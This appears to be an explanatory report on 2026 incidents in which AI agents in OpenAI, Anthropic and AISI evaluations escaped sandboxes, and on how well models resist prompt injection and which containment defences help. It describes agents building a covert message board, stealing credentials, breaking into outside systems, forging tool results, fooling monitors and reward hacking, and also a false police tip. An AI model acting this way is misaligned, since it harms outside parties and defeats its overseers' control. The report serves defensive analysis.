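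Most of the cases began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer or a public body measures how well a model can attack computers. The agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag, from a target. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block such work, because they want to measure the model's full ability. The safety of the test then depends largely on the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems.

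### OpenAI's missed signals

On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent kept looking for a way around the block and tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but it left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a file missing from its own task. More agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were communicating through the package service.

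By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Over the next eight weeks, OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected several signs of trouble.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response still did not grasp the board's significance |
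| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the package service | It rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had announced a break-in the day before | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
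| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | It began stopping the tests, and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but agents set up another on 8 July and regained internet access. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in public, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

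Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees, but its wording differed between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and in the technical report that they "could have".

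The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Unsolved tasks may still be solvable, but the test's creators had warned that some were probably impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them work for longer.

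OpenAI had a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitor covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, although OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert may not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

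### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, but with its cybersecurity filters off.

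OpenAI and the investigators emphasise different motives for the attack. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main driver. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

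The agents' chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined anyway, though some refused. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent held back from running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" on the board, then treated the post as permission. This resembles indirect prompt injection, because text from a party with no authority changed what the agent did, but here the text came from another agent rather than a human attacker.

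The two accounts also differ on how far the agents tampered with records. Wijk and colleagues found fake tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. Either way, a company that investigates an agent needs a record that the agent can't alter.

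The investigation had considerable limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. There was so much text that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though it was one of the models involved, and they warn that they may have missed errors or deception. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work, so the history of missed signals comes mainly from OpenAI.

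### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

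Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name, accessing a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

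Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. On this view, Claude followed its instructions but was mistaken about the environment it was in.

### An agent with permission to use the internet

In the case that AISI reported on 4 August, the agents had internet access because AISI wanted them to be able to download tools, not because of a wrong setting. AISI had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

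In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that several attempts had failed only because a person was alert.

By these figures, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are not a sound basis for comparing the two models, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that this agent had left behind.

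The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July, when it stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran, and general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual outgoing data. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when, or whether, the agents recognised that they were acting on the real world.

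### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, including one that did not come from a hacking test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

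An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Police records listed the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

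The harm was small compared with the break-ins, but the case is harder to dismiss as a product of unusual conditions, because nobody had asked the model to attack anything and it needed no special skill. Whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to anticipate every harmful one. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages but sending nothing, would have excluded the tip form even if nobody had thought of it.

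The same disclosure included cases where Claude models exploited flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data that its owners charged for.

### Failed containment or misaligned behaviour?

People disagree about whether these incidents happened mainly because the agents were poorly contained or because of how the models behaved. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's cases to a misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covers the OpenAI case and reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

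Anthropic itself changed its position on the incidents. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude had believed, writing that it should not have made them "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now describes one alignment problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and the other as recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

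This change followed new experiments in which Anthropic reran the incidents from chosen points with edited evidence, as Wang and colleagues had done with their harmful sessions. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation, the clearer signs should have stopped it. Anthropic also showed the original tool results, without the preceding text, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

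The other two models gave different results. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt might have prevented that incident. The internal research model, which had originally stopped by itself, continued the attack in most of the reruns. The reruns suggest it was partly luck that Anthropic's newest model had behaved best, a result from which the company had taken some comfort in July.

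Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

Evidence supports both explanations. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the choice of model also matters. In a simulated test that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The software and instructions around the model matter too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99% by using the instructions and harness from its coding product.

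The two explanations call for different repairs. Closing a network connection protects outsiders from that test, but the model keeps the same tendencies when someone gives it other work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The police tip was a much milder act, but it is a reason for some caution about that assessment.

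Both companies suspect that training contributed through reward hacking, where a model earns a reward by cheating and so becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind its main model, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model without this training did not misbehave as much.

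That experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, at least in simulations, but it does not show that this happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for that model's biased reasoning, which had not become more common during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which was part of the OpenAI investigation.

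### What the laboratories changed

The companies and AISI did not wait to settle the cause. Their changes cover both the test environments and the models' behaviour.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers of isolation | One flaw or wrong setting was enough to open a route to the internet | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Monitoring while a test runs | Staff discovered the actions days or months later | OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI |
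| Scope stated as instructions | The prompt made a false claim about internet access | Anthropic and its testing partners |
| Checks that tasks are solvable | Agents with impossible tasks looked for forbidden routes | Anthropic and its testing partners, AISI |
| A 30-minute rule for severe alerts | Staff let a test continue after an alert | OpenAI |
| Pauses in training, testing or internet access | The companies needed time to make repairs | OpenAI, Anthropic |

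Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI now puts separate network barriers around each sandbox and around the larger group of computers it runs on, so an agent that gets through one must still get through the other. It has also restricted or replaced shared services like the one that became the message board.

Anthropic's new real-time monitor can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that relies on an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. A separate monitor that reviews chains of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation.

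Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake. The old statement would be false in that case, which would give the model a reason to conclude that whatever it reaches must be simulated.

Checking that tasks are solvable removes one pressure on models to cheat. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards its models for recognising when a task is broken and then asking for clarification or stopping. This training could also help once models are deployed, since customers set impossible tasks by accident too.

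Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the activity continue. The alert that day was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

The pauses disrupted training and testing at both companies. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable, according to Bot Mutiny. The model had sent the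 police tip in July, before the August changes, so the tip doesn't show that those changes had failed.

### The agent as an insider

Security teams distinguish outsiders, who have to break in, from insiders, who already have access. The threat models that followed EchoLeak and similar attacks focused on outsiders whose text reaches a trusted agent. The agents at OpenAI were closer to insiders, because they built their first message board with credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal or privileged settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

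Any company that gives an agent access to its systems can take the same view. It covers both accidents and prompt injection, because a company can limit which systems an employee can reach without first deciding whether that employee is careless or acting for someone else.

Suppose the email assistant can't find Amy's reply because she sent it to the user's other account. A persistent assistant might request a password reset for that account, read the reset message in the mailbox it already controls, and log in. No attacker would be involved, and the assistant would have done what the user asked, but by means the user never approved. The user could prevent this by keeping reset messages where the assistant can't read them. A log that the assistant can't edit would reveal any attempt. A stop button that works from a phone would have let Summer Yue stop her assistant without running to the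 computer.

The comparison with an employee has limits. There is no reason to expect the threat of dismissal to deter an agent, as it may deter a person. Companies also usually plan for one dishonest employee or a small group, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials and divided up the work within days. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, because stopping a single agent in July would have left more than a thousand others on the message board.

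## How well do models now resist injected instructions?

The best current models seldom follow instructions a stranger planted in an email or web page. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's simple attacks could work more than half the time on the newest GPT-3 model. Against the strongest models of 2026, a single attempt usually succeeds a few per cent of the time at most. But an attacker who can keep trying, or who uses an attack the testers didn't think of, may do much better than the published figures suggest.

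### Defences that work through the model

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request second, while text that arrives through a tool, such as an email, has no authority of its own. When these sources conflict in training, the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one. This method assumes that genuine commands never come from the lowest-ranked source. The assumption is wrong when a user wants an agent to carry out the steps in a document, and the ranking gives little protection against hostile add-ons.

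The harness can also mark untrusted text, which researchers call spotlighting. For example, it can put a label or special characters around each email, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything inside as information only. This works only if the harness knows which text is untrusted and the model reads the marks correctly. The harness would probably not mark an email from a colleague with a grudge. The false-data attacks by Choi and colleagues show that models can misread where a piece of data ends.

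Another option is a classifier, a separate program that looks for attacks. Some classifiers scan text before the agent reads it. This works only if hostile text looks suspicious by itself and the classifier can interpret everything the agent can. The email in EchoLeak did not look suspicious, and Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to read languages or encodings that a simpler detector can't. Other detectors give the agent a test question with a known answer and check whether the untrusted text changes the result. An instruction that takes effect only after a particular request could pass that test.

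Other classifiers check what the agent is about to do. They can work without recognising hostile text, but they need information about what the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues tested marking untrusted text, adding rules to the developer's instructions and using a language model to check actions, and reported the results together. With these defences, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in none of 39 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2 of 39 and GPT-5.6-sol in 3 of 42. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow instructions in untrusted text more readily, caused harm in 11 of 39 and 10 of 39 respectively. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defences, Gemini and DeepSeek each caused harm in all three of their sessions, and the other models in none. Three sessions per model are very few, but the pattern makes sense because marking text as untrusted helps only if the model then ignores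 instructions in it.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The most detailed public comparison of models comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models.

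Each participant wrote one piece of content that an agent would read during a simulated task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

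To succeed, an attack usually had to stay hidden as well as do harm, since most users see only an agent's final answer. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the answer concealed it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, and every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

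These rates understate how often the agents took harmful actions, because they mostly exclude attacks that were evident from the agent's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

A model's general ability explained little of the difference in how often attacks succeeded. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2, in only 4.8% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more. If they are right, models won't become safer simply by becoming more capable.

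Some conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their additional filters. Most models also ran without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. Extended thinking may help models resist attacks a little. When the researchers later reran successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without.

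Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That is fair with respect to the attacker's access, but the rates are averages over people with very different skills. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and an expert might well succeed against Opus 4.5 more often than once in 200 attempts.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the competition. Participants saw only anonymous names for the models, so a company's reputation is less likely to have affected the results.

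### What developers report about newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025. The main evidence on newer models is in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe how it was tested. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's models.

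| Model | Test conditions | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, without extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
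| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | Average over attempts | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna | Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests | Average over attempts | 3.77% / 3.32% / 2.94% |

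Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it worked through a graphical interface. A single figure for a model can therefore mislead. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model browse.

OpenAI's 0.05% figure could mislead in a similar way because it covers only direct attacks. Indirect attacks, the kind that threaten an email assistant, succeeded about 75 times as often against the same model. TechRepublic notes that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

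Anthropic's models have clearly become better at resisting injected instructions, though not uniformly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, lists resistance to prompt injection as the largest gain in its tests of agent safety. By September, Opus 5.5 did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test without the extra safeguards that customers get, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

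Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't establish that its true failure rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent will face, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose their methods at random, so even that limit may be too low.

Google's models also seem to have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes how the company continuously tests past, current and future versions of Gemini with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Google DeepMind uses the results to make the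 models more resistant. Google also trains its models on attacks, as one part of a layered defence.

### Why old attacks make an easy test

Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve injection exploits that researchers had published against real products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In some sessions the agent never came across the hostile text, but the text reached the model in at least 108 of the 166 sessions whose logs were suitable for checking this. Even if both harmful sessions were among those 108, the models resisted in about 98% of them.

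Part of this success came from details missing in the rebuilds, such as whether a product displays images in the agent's reply. The researchers later reran eight of the exploits with changes such as restoring these details. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, then followed the injected instructions in five of them, while the current models each did so in between none and four. EchoLeak failed in every version. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected request as an attack and refused it.

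The same models did worse on attacks that were not copies of published exploits. In Wang and colleagues' 43 rebuilds with untrusted instructions, nearly all the harm came from those that did not copy a published exploit.

| Model | Sessions with harm, all 43 rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% |

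So the choice of model matters a great deal for this kind of attack, although it made little difference to how often the rebuilt incidents caused harm overall. A developer who tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash only on famous exploits would get far too favourable a result.

The competition gives more direct evidence that test results depend on which model the attacks had already beaten. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A test made from attacks that beat weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost immune, because it would leave out the attacks most likely to beat it.

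Fixed tests also miss many possible attacks. Of nine widely used benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined, most cover only a small part of the range. An attack can combine properties, such as being both hidden and conditional, and 13% of the possible pairs appeared in none of the nine. When the researchers varied such properties in 40 existing test cases, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

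An attacker who knows the defence can look for these gaps. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily defeat defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. Those results may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they were weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who could study them first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

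### What a small rate adds up to

Suppose that each hostile email has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the email assistant, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition. If every attempt is independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 5% after 10 emails, 39% after 100 and over 99% after 1,000. It would pass 50% after 139 emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

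Real attempts are seldom fully independent, as the figures for Opus 4.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark show. The middle column below shows the result of applying the same formula to the 4.7% success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for a hundred, probably because some targets are much harder than others. In the extreme case where an attack always works in 5% of situations and never in the rest, a hundred attempts against the same target would succeed 5% of the time on average, the same as a single attempt. Sending the same email again may also add little if the model reliably detects it.

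Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker, because people learn from failures. During the competition, success rates against several models rose after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had discovered a better method and reused it. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes.

That kind of reuse matters most for a product with many customers. If a thousand people use the same assistant, their risks are not independent, because an email that works against one person may work against many. A low average rate could therefore mean long periods without any theft, followed by many thefts at once. But a provider that notices repeated attempts can block the sender or train the model against the new method before it spreads.

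### Can developers rely on resistance alone?

When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than any of its benchmark scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). On Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded nearly two-thirds less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8.

Models also don't have to resist injected instructions perfectly to discourage criminals. If attackers already prefer cheaper methods such as phishing, each improvement in resistance gives them another reason not to attack agents. On this view, prompt injection could become a minor problem in practice even if nobody solves it completely.

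Cherny's strongest claim was about the model combined with other defences. According to the fuller quotation in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, the success rate of injections falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes that detect injection and with Auto Mode, a setting in which Claude Code checks actions itself instead of asking the user about each one. This supports using several defences together more than it supports trusting any one model.

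Other developers are more cautious. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind expects robustness to require "defenses imposed at each layer of an AI system stack" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Dziemian and colleagues also conclude that training is not enough, and recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

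The cautious view has better support for any agent that can do serious damage. Developers can test a model only against attacks they have collected, and the competition suggests that a new attack strong enough to beat the best model will often beat the others as well. How much this matters depends on the agent's access. A 2% failure rate may be tolerable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, because a successful attack usually results in a bad summary. The email assistant can forward a contract or a password reset, so a single successful attack could cause its owner a serious loss.

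## Which limits outside the model prevent harm?

An agent can do damage only through its harness and the systems the harness connects to. Whoever runs the agent can set limits in both places, and those limits hold even when the model makes the worst possible choice. An email assistant without permission to delete mail can't empty the inbox, whether a stranger's message or a misread request led it to try. The strictest limits have done very well in tests, but they block useful work, and several depend on a person reading each request before approving it.

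### Access, sandboxes and caps

The simplest limit is to withhold access. After cases like the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials, the passwords and keys to live systems, in an account the agent can't use. If Claude Code had held credentials only for Grigorev's new website, it could still have run the same Terraform command, but Amazon's cloud would have blocked it from deleting the course platform.

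Separate credentials also help when an agent can get into a system but shouldn't do everything there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. In the rebuilt Australian portal case, agents used a saved sign-in to enter a restricted area. A separate account for the agent can be denied access to that area.

AI companies strengthened their sandboxes after their own agents attacked outside systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't prevent misuse of a channel it leaves open. If it permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

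Caps and allowlists limit individual actions. One agent in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues was supposed to send 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), but got the units wrong and transferred tokens worth $441,000. A cap of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer, even if nobody had foreseen that mistake. An allowlist names the commands, websites or recipients an agent may use and blocks all others.

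Each control answers a particular kind of failure and leaves something open.

| Control | Failure it answers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Agents deleted live data at Replit and DataTalks.Club | The agent can damage whatever its task does require |
| Sandbox | Agents in tests reached outside systems | Data can leave through a permitted channel |
| Spending cap | An agent sent $441,000 by mistake | The agent can make many payments below the cap |
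| Allowlist | Copilot and Agentforce could send data to outsiders | An approved site can pass data on or change hands |
| Confirmation by a person | Amazon's Kiro deleted an environment without a colleague's approval | The person may approve without reading |
| Data-flow tracking | Agents followed instructions in strangers' text | The agent can make mistakes, or use a hostile tool |

### How CaMeL tracks data

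Suppose the user tells the email assistant to forward the latest contract to the lawyer Amy names in her email. The assistant needs to read mail, open the contract and write to someone new, so least privilege can't remove any of these permissions. A theft would use the same tools and file, and would differ only in who chose the recipient. Data-flow tracking can record who made that choice.

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that it extends Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant built on two models. A privileged model talks to the user and directs the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content so that the privileged model never sees it. The DeepMind researchers found that an attacker could still misdirect the tools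 in the 2023 design by manipulating what the quarantined model returns. For example, if a user asks the assistant to send a contract to their lawyer, a hostile email could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the contract there.

CaMeL's privileged model starts by writing a short program from the user's request alone. The program has four steps: find Amy's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the lawyer's address, fetch the contract, and send it to that address. Because the privileged model writes it before anything opens the email, text in the email can't add a step such as forwarding the whole inbox.

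An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. It attaches labels to every piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may read it. When the program derives something new from existing data, the new item inherits the restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules, in which ⊔ means combining two labels:

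trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

readers(x) ⊔ readers(y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The second rule keeps only the people who may read both sources. If the user, Amy and Bob may read a contract, and the user, Bob and Carol may read a memo, only the user and Bob may read a summary of the two. The labels in the forwarding task might look like this.

| Data | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
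| Amy's email | Amy | No | The user and Amy |
| The lawyer's address | Amy's email | No | The user and Amy |
| The contract | The user's files | Yes | The user and Amy |

Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Policies differ between systems, but the one Kolluri and colleagues use for sending data amounts to this:

allow if (the decision to send and the recipient both come from trusted data) or (every recipient may already read what is sent)

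The user's request is trusted, so the decision to send passes. But the address came from Amy's email, and the lawyer isn't among the contract's readers, so neither condition holds, and the assistant has to stop and ask the user about the address. The interpreter can require this without determining who wrote the email. The question is unnecessary if Amy wrote it herself, but it gives the user a chance to prevent a theft if an attacker did.

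If the user had typed the lawyer's address into the request, the first condition would hold and the contract would go out without a question, even if Amy's email contained hostile instructions elsewhere.

### What tracking costs, and what it misses

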